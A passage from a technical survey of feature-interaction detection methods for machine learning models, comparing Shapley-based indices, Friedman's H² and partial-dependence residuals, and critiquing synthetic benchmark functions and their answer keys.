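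For $x_1x_2(1-x_3)(1-x_4)$, the index is 1/3 for the pairs (1,2) and (3,4) and −1/6 for the other four, so it detects all six. But it averages signed differences, which can cancel. For $x_1x_2-2x_1x_2x_3$, the difference for the pair (1,2) is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so the index is zero. ArchDetect squares the differences before averaging them and gives this pair a score of 1.

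An equivalent formula shows what happens to higher-order interactions. It uses the Möbius transform, which splits $v$ into one term for each set of features:

$$m(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works this out for two features. The term for the pair is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$, the second-order difference at the baseline. Adding $m(T)$ over all sets $T$ within $S$ gives $v(S)$. So when each feature is either present or absent, any model is a sum of products, and $m(T)$ is the coefficient of the product of the features in $T$. In the example above, $m(\{1,2\})=1$ and $m(\{1,2,3\})=-2$.

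In these terms, the index for any set $S$ is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

The denominator follows from the shuffling. A product contributes to the difference for a pair only if all its other members are already present. The pair counts as one player, so the product involves $|T|-1$ players, and the pair comes last among them with probability $1/(|T|-1)$. In the example, the index is $1/1-2/2=0$, as before. For a single feature the denominator is $|T|$, so the ordinary Shapley value divides each term equally among its members. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) also derives this result.

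The pair scores of the Shapley interaction index therefore include a share of every higher-order interaction. This agrees with an answer key that counts $x_1x_2x_3$ as three true pairs, but a high score doesn't show whether the pair interacts by itself or only with a third feature. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) gives an inverse formula that recovers $v$, but it needs the index values of all sets, not just the pairs.

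### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

The Shapley values of single features already add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. The Shapley interaction index adds pair scores to that sum, so it does not divide the prediction among features and pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted scores that do, a property they call efficiency.

The Shapley-Taylor index requires the user to choose the largest set size to score. If this is two, each single feature gets $v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$, its effect at the baseline. Each pair gets its second-order difference averaged over random orderings of the features, with the features that come before both members as the context. In each ordering, the term $m(T)$ for a larger set $T$ goes entirely to the two members of $T$ that come last. Averaged over orderings, each pair in $T$ therefore gets $m(T)$ divided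 by the number of pairs in $T$.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the single-feature scores of Shapley-Taylor ignore every context except the baseline. They start from another property of Shapley values, which are the best additive approximation to $v$ in a weighted least-squares sense. Faith-Shap adds pairs to the approximation and chooses the scores $e$ so that

$$v(S)\approx e_\varnothing+\sum_{i\in S}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}e_{ij}$$

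for every set $S$. The approximation must be exact for the empty set and the full set, which gives efficiency. Any other set of size $s$ has a weight proportional to $1/\left[\binom{p}{s}s(p-s)\right]$, the same weighting that produces ordinary Shapley values when there are no pair terms.

For pairs, all these methods compute a weighted average of second-order differences. With four features, a pair has one context in which both other features are absent, two in which only one is present, and one in which both are present. The table gives the total weight of each kind of context.

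| Method | What it averages | Both absent | One present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | squared differences | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley interaction index | signed differences | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | signed differences | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | signed differences | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |

If the model has no interactions beyond pairs, the second-order difference is the same in every context, so the weights do not affect the score. The three signed indices then give identical pair scores, as *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) confirms for a single two-way interaction. They can disagree about a pair only if it is part of a higher-order interaction. For example, a three-way term of size $c$ adds $c/3$ to each pair's score under Shapley-Taylor and $c/2$ under the other two.

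The pair scores of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also depend on the largest set size scored. If the user computes Shapley-Taylor scores for triples as well, a pair's score is its second-order difference at the baseline and no longer includes any share of larger interactions. Reports of these scores should therefore state both the index and the largest set size.

Computing any of the three indices exactly takes $2^p$ predictions. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) presents a single sampling method that can approximate all of them. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest averaging over a sample of orderings, but for text they first selected the features with the largest individual attributions and computed exact scores only for those. This selection can discard an interacting pair. For example, in an exclusive-or with both inputs on, a feature raises the output by 1 if it joins first and lowers it by 1 if it joins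 second, so its Shapley value is zero, even though the index for the pair is $0-1-1+0=-2$.

### What replaces an absent feature

Computing $v(S)$ requires choosing values to replace the absent features. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, as in ArchDetect. For tabular data, the baseline can be an average. Dhamdhere and colleagues replace features of a house, such as its number of rooms, with their training-data averages. A fixed baseline needs only one prediction for each set, but a feature that equals its baseline gets a score of zero with every other feature, as in Integrated Hessians.

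Marginal sampling takes the absent features from rows of the data instead and averages the predictions:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_Z\left[f(x_S,Z_{\setminus S})\right].$$

Each row $Z$ supplies all the absent features together, so they remain correlated with one another but not with the features that are present. Here, if two features are independent with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the function $x_1x_2$ has a second-order difference of $(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$. This score is zero when either feature equals its mean, so this kind of detector must be run on many inputs to determine whether a model contains an interaction.

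Marginal sampling can combine the height of a tall adult with the weight of a small child. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn that a model was trained on few or no such combinations, so its predictions for them may be meaningless. A fixed baseline has the same problem.

Conditional sampling avoids it by drawing the absent features from their distribution given the present ones:

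$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

This distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* approximates it by finding the two features most correlated with the one being replaced, then drawing replacement values from the training rows closest to the input on those two features.

Conditional sampling can produce nonzero interaction scores for a model that has no interactions. Suppose $f=x_1+x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and the input is (1,1). When only the first feature is present, the expected value of the second is 0.9, so the prediction is 1.9.

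| | Neither present | First only | Second only | Both | Second-order difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | −1.8 |

The −1.8 arises because the two features are redundant, so learning the second adds little if the first is already known. That may be useful to know about the data, but it is not an interaction in the model. A test whose answer key comes from the model's formula should therefore use a fixed baseline or marginal sampling. If the model is fitted, the test should also avoid strongly correlated features.

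### Functional ANOVA and partial dependence

The Möbius transform decomposes one prediction relative to a baseline. The functional ANOVA decomposes the whole function over the data:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=g_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\cdots+g_{1\ldots p}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $g_0$ is the average prediction, each $g_j$ is a main effect, and each $g_{jk}$ is what the pair adds beyond its main effects. If the features are independent, one computes the terms in order of size. The main effect is $g_j(x_j)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_j]-g_0$, and the pair term is

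$$g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_j,x_k]-g_j(x_j)-g_k(x_k)-g_0.$$

Each term averages to zero over any one of its features, which makes the decomposition unique, and the variances of the terms add up to the variance of $f$. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for dependent features, Giles Hooker replaced the zero-average condition with a weaker one that still gives a unique decomposition.

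A pair detector doesn't need the full decomposition. It can start from a table of the pair's partial dependence, in which each cell is the average prediction over the rows of data for one combination of the two features' values. Gao and Sun remove the main effects from each cell and keep a residual:

$$\text{residual}=\text{cell}-\text{row mean}-\text{column mean}+\text{overall mean}.$$

The earlier table with one changed cell can serve as an example. Its overall mean is 103.3.

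| | $x_1=1$ | $x_1=2$ | $x_1=3$ | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=0$ | 100 | 90 | 70 | 86.7 |
| $x_2=1$ | 120 | 110 | 130 | 120 |
| Column mean | 110 | 100 | 100 | 103.3 |
| Residual, $x_2=0$ | 6.7 | 6.7 | −13.3 | 0 |
| Residual, $x_2=1$ | −6.7 | −6.7 | 13.3 | 0 |

The first residual, for example, is $100-86.7-110+103.3=6.7$. Every residual is zero for the original additive table. Changing a single cell by 40 produces residuals in all six cells because it also shifts the row and column means. But removing the main effects does not alter the changed table's second-order differences. The second-order difference between $x_1=1$ and $x_1=3$ is $13.3+13.3+6.7+6.7=40$ for the residuals, the same as for the predictions.

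The interaction energy is the mean square of the residuals, 88.9 in this example. For a numerical feature, Gao and Sun use quantiles as the grid values and weight them equally. For a categorical feature, they weight the values by frequency. Molnar and colleagues point out that evenly spaced values can include many unrealistic ones if the feature has outliers, which gives quantiles an advantage. With 12 values for each feature and 3,000 rows of data, as in Gao and Sun's experiments, one pair of features requires 432,000 predictions.

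Friedman's $H^2$ divides the interaction energy by the total variation of the table, the mean squared deviation from its overall mean:

$$H^2=\frac{\text{interaction energy}}{\text{main-effect energy}+\text{interaction energy}}.$$

In the example, the main effects contribute 300, so $H^2=88.9/388.9=0.23$, which means about 23% of the variation in the table comes from the interaction. Adding a large main effect of $x_1$ to the model would lower $H^2$ but leave the interaction energy unchanged. Gao and Sun prove that dividing by the total can rank a weaker interaction above a stronger one.

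The original statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, has no grid. It evaluates the partial dependence functions at the pairs of values that occur in the data:

$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_i\left(P_{jk}^{(i)}-P_j^{(i)}-P_k^{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i\left(P_{jk}^{(i)}\right)^2}.$$

Here $P_{jk}^{(i)}$ is the partial dependence on both features at the values in row $i$, and $P_j^{(i)}$ and $P_k^{(i)}$ are the partial dependences on each feature alone, all shifted to have a mean of zero. A grid includes every combination of values, even ones that never occur together. The original form uses only combinations of the two features that occur in the data, although its averages over the remaining features can still include unrealistic inputs. But if the features are correlated, the main effects and the interaction in the original form are no longer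 exactly orthogonal, so $H^2$ is no longer an exact share of the variation.

Friedman and Popescu knew that a high $H^2$ need not mean an important interaction. They suggest dividing by the variance of the model's predictions to find only the influential ones. They also define a version that compares one feature with all others together, which needs only $p$ scores. One can then examine pairs among the features that score high.

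Partial dependence can average an interaction away, as in the earlier example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with $x_3$ equal to −1 as often as +1. Examining each row's curve before averaging can avoid this. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) uses a decision tree to group rows whose curves have similar shapes. The features the tree splits on are the likely interaction partners.

In an example from the paper, the output is linear in $x_2$. The slope is −8, increased by 8 if $x_1>0$ and by 16 if $x_3=0$. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the slopes −8, 0, 8 and 16 are equally common. The partial dependence has a slope of 4, which matches none of the rows. A split on $x_3$ removes 80% of the variance in the slopes and a split on $x_1$ removes 20%, so the method can rank $x_3$ as the stronger partner. It can still miss an interaction if no single split reduces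 the variance. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with independent features that are each −1 or +1 equally often, half the curves for $x_1$ rise and half fall, and this remains true within each group after a split on $x_2$ or $x_3$.

### SHAP interaction values for tree ensembles

SHAP is a widely used method that explains a prediction by the Shapley values of its features. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, extend it to pairs. In the form that Herbinger and colleagues give in *REPID*, $v(S)$ is the partial dependence on the features in $S$ at the input's own values, which amounts to marginal sampling. The value for features $j$ and $k$ is half the Shapley interaction index,

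$$\Phi_{jk}=\Phi_{kj}=\tfrac12 I_{jk},$$

because each pair appears twice in the table of results. The diagonal contains what is left of each feature's Shapley value $\phi_j$ after subtracting its interactions:

$$\Phi_{jj}=\phi_j-\sum_{k\neq j}\Phi_{jk}.$$

Each row therefore adds up to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Comparisons with other implementations of the Shapley interaction index must allow for the factor of two. Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn against reading the diagonal as the main effects in a model's formula. For example, in the model $x_1+x_2+x_3+cx_1x_2x_3$, with actual values of 1 and baselines of 0, each feature has a Shapley value of $1+c/3$ and each pair has an index of $c/2$. Subtracting half the index for each of the two partners leaves a diagonal entry of $1+c/3-c/2=1-c/6$, which is negative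 when $c$ exceeds 6.

For a tree ensemble, software can compute these values exactly. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features on the path to it. Because the index of a sum is the sum of the indices, the software can treat each leaf separately and ignore features that are not on its path. A leaf at depth 6 involves at most six features, so it has at most 64 combinations of present and absent features, even if the data have 50 features.

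The structure of the trees also rules out some interactions. Two features can interact only if at least one path contains splits on both, so an ensemble whose trees each have a single split is additive. But features that share a path don't necessarily interact. Friedman and Popescu note that the contributions of different trees can cancel, so one has to analyse the ensemble's predictions rather than count shared paths.

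Each SHAP interaction value describes one prediction. To rank feature pairs for a whole model, one must combine the values from many rows, for example by averaging their absolute values so that positive and negative values don't cancel.

### Correlated inputs

Correlated inputs affect what a model learns as well as how a detector scores it. Friedman and Popescu describe how an accurate model can acquire an interaction that the generating function lacks. If the output depends on one feature in a nonlinear but additive way, the model can fit that dependence with the feature alone or with an interaction between it and a correlated feature. Suppose the true function is $x_1^2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The product $x_1x_2$ then explains about 90% of the variance of $x_1^2$. A model that has learned the product contains an interaction, so a detector that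 reports it is correct about the model, even though the generating function has no interaction.

Dhamdhere and colleagues saw a related pattern in a random forest that predicts house prices. In most of the influential pairs, the interaction had the opposite sign to the main effects, so the two features partly substituted for each other. The researchers suspect this happens because the features are correlated.

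For tree ensembles, Friedman and Popescu propose discouraging such interactions during training. When a tree chooses its next split, the method takes the estimated improvement for each feature already used higher on the same path and multiplies it by a factor greater than 1. A path that begins with $x_1$ is then more likely to split on $x_1$ again than on a correlated $x_2$. They recommend the largest factor that doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out data, because too large a factor would also suppress real interactions.

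## Choosing test functions and labelling their true pairs

To build a synthetic test, a researcher writes a formula, chooses a range or distribution for its inputs and draws several thousand rows. The formula gives the output for each row, usually with some random noise added. The researcher then trains a model on these rows, runs the detector on the model, and checks the reported pairs against an answer key, a list of the pairs that interact in the formula. The key depends on the input ranges as well as the formula, because two features can interact over one range and be exactly additive over another.

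### The functions F1 to F10

Later papers often reuse the ten functions, F1 to F10, that Tsang and colleagues used to test Neural Interaction Detection (NID). The functions mix pairwise and higher-order interactions of different strengths, and some of the interactions overlap. Three of them are

$$F_1=\pi^{x_1x_2}\sqrt{2x_3}-x_2x_7-\frac{x_9}{x_{10}}\sqrt{\frac{x_7}{x_8}}+\log(x_3+x_5)-\arcsin x_4,$$

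$$F_5=x_8x_9x_{10}+|x_6+x_7|+e^{(x_4+x_5)/2}+\left(1+x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2\right)^{-1},$$

$$F_7=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i+\max(x_3x_4+x_6,\,0)+\left(\frac{|x_7|}{1+|x_9|}\right)^5+(\arctan x_1+\arctan x_2)^2-\left(1+(x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8)^2\right)^{-1}.$$

Tsang and colleagues trace F1 to a 2004 paper by Giles Hooker and note that Sorokina and colleagues also used the function. Some of the ten functions are closely related. F2 is a variant of F1 with absolute values and added constants, and F4 is F3 plus $(x_1x_4)^2$. Each function nominally has ten inputs, but $x_6$ does not appear in F1 to F4, and F10 uses only seven.

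Tsang and colleagues drew all inputs uniformly from −1 to 1, except in F1, which kept the ranges from the earlier papers. F1 could not have used the new range, because $\sqrt{2x_3}$ is undefined for negative $x_3$. As printed, F2 has the same problem with a square root of $x_7$, and F3 and F4 raise $x_3$ to a fractional power. Anyone who reimplements these three functions must alter the formulas slightly.

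Chen and colleagues reused the functions to test their detector, DIAMOND. They describe all inputs as uniform from 0 to 1, which avoids negative numbers. But F1 then has no finite average, because it divides by $x_{10}$, which can be arbitrarily small. A few rows with a tiny $x_{10}$ would dominate the data, so a new test that includes F1 should keep $x_{10}$ well above zero.

### The labelling rule

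In the answer key for F1 to F10, a pair counts as true if both features appear in the same term of the formula. A term with $k$ features therefore contributes $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. F5 has two terms with three features each and two terms with two each, so it has $3+3+1+1=8$ true pairs. F7 has 14, ten of them from the term that contains the product of five features.

This rule never misses a true pair. If no term contains both $x_i$ and $x_j$, we can group the terms with $x_i$ into one function and all other terms into a second. The first function does not contain $x_j$ and the second does not contain $x_i$, so by definition the pair does not interact.

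However, two features can share a term without interacting, as in $\log(x_ix_j)$, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of an additive function. The key therefore includes every pair that interacts, but may also include some that don't.

### Labelled pairs that barely interact

Gao and Sun checked these labels while testing their own detector, LENS. They generated the data with Chen and colleagues' code and computed the strength of every labelled pair, which is the square root of its interaction energy, directly from the formula. They then divided each strength by the standard deviation of the whole function, which they call its spread.

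Of the 104 labelled pairs, 40 have a strength below 2% of the spread. Gao and Sun attribute 38 of these to splitting higher-order terms into pairs and find that the other two do not interact at all. The following counts come from their results for individual functions.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 11 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 104 |
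| Strength above 2% | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 64 |

Gao and Sun don't name the two pairs without an interaction, but the formulas show which they are. The first is (6,7) in F5. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, their sum is never negative, so $|x_6+x_7|$ equals $x_6+x_7$, which has no interaction. When the inputs range from −1 to 1, the pair does interact. With values of 1, the second-order difference is $2-0-0+2=4$ for baselines of −1 and $2-1-1+0=0$ for baselines of 0.

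The second is (3,6) in F7. When the features range from 0 to 1, $x_3x_4+x_6$ is never negative, so $\max(x_3x_4+x_6,0)$ reduces to $x_3x_4+x_6$. Features 3 and 4 still interact through their product, but $x_6$ is only added, so it interacts with neither of them in this term. The pair (4,6) still interacts because both features also appear in the product of five features. No other labelled pair in the ten functions becomes additive on this range. The detection results fit this explanation. FAST, an older detector in the comparison, found 0.88 of the labelled pairs in F5 (7 of 8) and 0.93 in F7 (13 of 14).

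Chen and colleagues' answer key was therefore correct for the original range but not for the new one. On the new range, a detector gets credit for wrongly reporting (6,7) in F5 and a lower power score for correctly leaving it out. Results on F5 are not directly comparable between papers that use different input ranges.

The term with five features in F7 shows how splitting produces weak pairs. A product of five numbers between 0 and 1 is usually tiny, and its square averages $(1/3)^5$, or about 0.004. For small products, the term is approximately

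$$-1+x_4^2x_5^2x_6^2x_7^2x_8^2.$$

We find the strength of the pair (5,8) by averaging over the other three features in the term, whose squares each average 1/3. This leaves $x_5^2x_8^2/27$. After removing the main effects, the interaction has a typical size of about 0.003. The standard deviation of F7 is about 1.4, so the strength is about 0.2% of the spread, a tenth of the 2% threshold. The other nine pairs in the term are equally weak. Of the 14 labelled pairs in F7, only (1,2), (3,4) and (7,9) exceed the threshold.

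The range also affects higher-order terms, but in the opposite direction. In F5, the term $x_8x_9x_{10}$ averages to zero over $x_{10}$ when the inputs run from −1 to 1, so the pair (8,9) interacts under the definition of Sorokina and colleagues but not under the partial dependence definition. When the inputs run from 0 to 1, the average is $x_8x_9/2$, so the pair interacts under both definitions. An answer key should therefore state its definition as well as its ranges.

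Tsang and colleagues had already noticed a weak interaction on the original range. The term $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$ in F6 is close to a sum of three separate parabolas. When they gave their network extra parts for main effects, those parts fitted most of the term, and NID gave the three pairs in it little or no interaction strength.

Labelling weak interactions as true pairs limits the scores detectors can reach in practice. A detector that finds all 64 stronger pairs and none of the other 40 finds only 62% of the labelled pairs, so it would look mediocre even if the pairs it missed had no practical importance.

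The choice of 2% is open to criticism because LENS reports only pairs with a strength of at least 2%, so leaving weaker pairs out of the key favours it. Gao and Sun acknowledge that the figures match and report that LENS keeps a similar lead over DIAMOND with a threshold of 1%. The two pairs with no interaction are errors in the key whatever the threshold.

Of these 40 pairs, a better key would count only the two additive ones as false, because the other 38 do interact, though weakly. It would leave those 38 out of the main score, so that a detector neither gains nor loses by reporting them. The test could report separately how many weak pairs each detector finds.

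### Functions without interactions

All ten functions contain interactions, so they can't be used to test whether a detector returns an empty list when there are none. That test requires a null design, which is a function with no interactions. Judged by the formula, every pair a detector reports for a null design is an error.

Gao and Sun pair a null design with a design that has three interactions. All features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the numbering starts at 0. Their Sparse design is

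$$1.5x_0x_1+x_2x_3+0.75x_4x_5+\sin x_6+0.5x_7^2+0.5x_8,$$

and their Additive design keeps only the last three terms. Each dataset has 20,000 rows, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.25.

The main effects make the null design a harder test. If the output were pure noise, a model would have little to learn, and a detector might return an empty list for that reason alone. With main effects, a model trained on an additive function can contain an interaction. Gao and Sun give the example of $ax_1+bx_2$, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A tree with three leaves might split on $x_1$ first and then on $x_2$ only where $x_1=1$. It predicts $a+b$ and $a-b$ where $x_1=1$, and $-a$ for both values of $x_2$ where $x_1=-1$. The second-order difference is $(a+b)-(a-b)-(-a)+(-a)=2b$, so the tree contains an interaction that the formula lacks. Further trees in a large ensemble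 can correct most of this error, but some may remain.

The Sparse design is easy in two respects. First, its three interactions are strong. Even the weakest, $0.75x_4x_5$, has a standard deviation about a third as large as that of the whole function, so the design is better at revealing false pairs than at measuring sensitivity to weak interactions. Second, the interacting features have no main effects, so the design can't test whether strong main effects hide an interaction. F1 to F10 test this better because many of their interacting features also have main effects.

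### Irrelevant features

The original ten-input functions have 45 possible pairs, and on average about 10 of them are labelled true. A detector that picked pairs at random would be right 23% of the time. Chen and colleagues make the task harder by adding 20 inputs that don't affect the output, which raises the number of possible pairs to 435 and lowers the success rate of random picks to 2.4%. Gao and Sun vary the number of features in their own designs from 10 to 50, which raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 1,225. Their Sparse design has three true pairs at every size, so it can be used to test whether a detector's list grows with the number of candidates.

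Irrelevant features are especially useful for testing scores that are ratios, such as Friedman's $H^2$. Gao and Sun consider the function $10x_1+x_1x_2$, where all features are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a fitted model that adds a tiny error, $\varepsilon x_3x_4$. Because $x_1$ has a large main effect, the true pair's $H^2$ is only 1/101. The irrelevant pair has no main effects, so its $H^2$ is 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. $H^2$ therefore ranks the irrelevant pair above the true one, which a test without $x_3$ and $x_4$ could not reveal.

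A test also needs important features that don't interact with each other. Chen and colleagues found that many detectors give such pairs higher scores than pairs of random features. In the Sparse design, $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$ are such features.

### Correlated copies of active features

Real features are often correlated, but the inputs of F2 to F10 are independent. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) warn in *Can I Trust You More?* that an interaction's signal can spread over correlated features, weakening it for each one. Their method avoids this by sampling features independently around an input. A test for detectors that run on ordinary data should include correlated features.

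In Gao and Sun's Pair-corr design, the only interaction is $x_0x_1$. Feature $x_2$ is a noisy copy of $x_0$, and $x_3$ is a noisy copy of $x_1$, each with a correlation of 0.9. This creates three proxy pairs, (0,3), (1,2) and (2,3), which may score as interacting only because of the correlation. The product $x_1x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with the true product $x_0x_1$, and $x_2x_3$ has a correlation of 0.81, so a model can fit part of the true interaction through the wrong features. In the answer key, all three proxy pairs are false because the formula doesn't contain them, even though the fitted model may.

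Their Additive-corr design has similar copies but no interactions. Comparing the two designs shows whether a detector reports correlated features even without an interaction to spread.

Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, use correlation differently. They look for the features that interact with $x_1$ in

$$3x_1+x_2+\cdots+x_6+x_1x_2+x_1e^{x_3}+x_1^2x_4+x_1^2\log(|x_5|+1)+\sin(\pi x_1x_6).$$

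The correct answer is $x_2$ to $x_6$, and three other features are irrelevant. In one version of the test, $x_1$ has a correlation of about 0.85 with both $x_4$, which interacts with it, and $x_7$, which is irrelevant. A detector that either reports or ignores every feature strongly correlated with $x_1$ will therefore get one of these two wrong.

Two other versions have independent features but add higher-order terms, such as $x_1x_2x_3$ and $\cos(\pi x_1x_2x_4)$. These terms involve only features that already interact with $x_1$, so the correct answer is the same in every version. Apart from random variation, any change in a detector's results must come from the correlation or the higher-order terms. Heiß and colleagues first run their detector on the formula itself, which rules out errors from training, and then on four kinds of trained model.

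### Varying interaction strength and correlation separately

The formulas above have fixed interaction strengths. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use a family of functions in which $\tau$ sets the interaction strength and $\rho$ sets the correlation between features. They built it to test explanations of single features, but it is also obvious which pairs interact.

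The family combines an additive part $A$ with an interaction part

$$H=x_1x_2+x_3x_4+0.8x_5x_6.$$

The additive part includes a sine, a square and several linear terms, and gives main effects to the interacting features too. After scaling both parts to a variance of 1, Selbæk and Hammer define

$$f=\kappa\left(\sqrt{1-\tau}\,A+\sqrt{\tau}\,H\right),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the standard deviation of $f$ to 2.5. They vary $\tau$ from 0, which is a null design, to 0.75 with independent features. They also vary $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.85 with $\tau$ fixed at 0.2. All pairs of features have the same correlation.

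If the features are independent, interactions account for a share of exactly $\tau$ of the variance, because each feature has a mean of zero. Given only $x_1$, the expected value of $x_1x_2$ is $x_1$ times the mean of $x_2$, which is zero. The same holds for every product in $H$ and every single feature, so no additive function can reproduce any part of $H$.

The two settings are no longer independent once $\rho$ exceeds zero. The expected value of $x_1x_2$ given $x_1$ is then $\rho x_1^2$, which is a main effect. The best additive function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ reproduces a share

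$$\frac{4\rho^2}{(1+\rho^2)^2}$$

of the product's variance. This is 30% for a correlation of 0.3, 78% for 0.6, and 97% for 0.85. The second-order difference of the formula is the same in all three cases, so the answer key does not change. But as the correlation rises, a model has less and less reason to learn the interaction.

The scale of the output also matters. For classification, Selbæk and Hammer treat $f$ as the log-odds of the outcome but explain the models' probabilities. When $\tau=0$, the log-odds are additive but the probabilities are not, so this is a null design only for a detector that uses log-odds.

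## Training a model on a planted interaction and checking what it learned

An answer key derived from a formula lists the pairs that interact in the formula, but a detector works on the fitted model. The model may not learn some of those interactions, and it may learn others that aren't in the formula. So when a detector misses a planted pair, either the detector has failed or the model never learned the interaction, and the score alone doesn't show which.

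### The same test on a formula and on fitted models

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Sejong Oh separates the two explanations by running the detectors first on the true function, as if it were the model, and then on models trained on data from it. Errors in the first run come from the detector. Any additional errors in the second run come from training, or from a detector that works poorly on that kind of model.

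There are eight scenarios, each with eight features between 0 and 1. One is additive. The others are

- $x_1+x_2+5x_3x_4$, once with independent features and once with $x_1$ and $x_3$ strongly correlated;
- $2x_1-5x_1x_2+x_3$;
- $3x_1x_2-3x_3x_4+x_5$;
- the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, plus $0.5x_3$;
- $10x_1x_2x_3$;
- a function that equals $4x_1x_2$ if $x_5>0.5$ and $x_1$ otherwise.

Oh trained three models on 3,000 slightly noisy rows: a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees; XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones; and a neural network. The table gives precision averaged over the seven scenarios with interactions. If a scenario has $k$ true pairs, precision is the share of true pairs among the $k$ highest-scoring pairs.

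| Score | Ranking | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | per prediction | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SHAP interaction values | per prediction | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Second-order difference at the input | per prediction | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Shapley interaction index | whole model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
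| Friedman's $H^2$ | whole model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

Only rows with the same kind of ranking are comparable. $H^2$ gives one ranking for the whole model, so its 0.15 should be compared with the 1.00 in the row above, which comes from averaging the Shapley index over many predictions. The 0.94 and 0.95 come from ranking the pairs separately for each prediction, which is harder because a true interaction can be weak at a particular input.

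The averaged index ranked the true pairs first for every model in every scenario. The fitted models had therefore learned the planted interactions, so the low precision of $H^2$ can't be due to the models missing them. On the network, $H^2$ did little better than a random ranking of the 28 pairs, which would score about 0.06. The likely cause is again the division by total variation, which favours faint interactions between irrelevant features.

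The additive scenario shows how much interaction training alone can introduce into a model. Every pair scores exactly zero on the true function, but on the fitted models the largest Shapley index was about 4% of the output's standard deviation for the two tree ensembles and about 1% for the network.

### Interactions replaced by main effects

Oh's planted interactions are strong, so a model that ignored them would predict badly. For weaker ones a model may do almost as well without the interaction. An example is the square-root term of F6, one of the functions on which Tsang and colleagues tested NID:

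$$F_6=\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}+\cos(x_5+x_6-x_8)+e^{1+|x_1x_2|}-e^{1+|x_3+x_4|}.$$

They trained two kinds of network on it. One was an ordinary network with four hidden layers. The other added a small separate network for each feature. The outputs of these small networks join the rest only in the final sum, so they can represent main effects but not interactions. The L1 penalty applied only to the main network, which favored moving main effects into the small ones.

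On F6, NID had an AUC of 0.98 with the ordinary network but only 0.70 with the separate networks. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. F6 has eight true pairs, three of them from the square-root term. If the other five outranked every false pair in the separate networks, these three outranked only a fifth of the false pairs on average.

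Tsang and colleagues attribute the drop to the near-additivity of the square root, described earlier. When all inputs range from −1 to 1, a sum of three parabolas explains about 96% of the square root term's variance. The term is also a small part of F6, whose second exponential varies far more. A model that replaces the square root with parabolas therefore misses only about 0.03% of the function's variance, so learning the interaction would barely reduce its error.

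The AUC of 0.98 doesn't establish that the ordinary network learned the interaction and the other did not. An ordinary network has to build its parabolas from the same hidden units it uses for everything else. NID scores two features by the units they share, so it could rank these pairs highly, and match the answer key, even if the network had learned only main effects.

### Main effects that become interactions

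On F2 and F4 the separate networks had the opposite effect, raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.85 on F2 and from 0.85 to 0.996 on F4. According to Tsang and colleagues, both functions contain main effects that an ordinary network models as false interactions with other features. This can't fully explain the result on F4, which equals F3 plus $(x_1x_4)^2$. F3 has the same separate terms in $x_9$ and $x_{10}$, but the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.999 on it. The added term may be what lowered the ordinary network's AUC on F4, because it brings main effects of $x_1$ and $x_4$ as well as an interaction.

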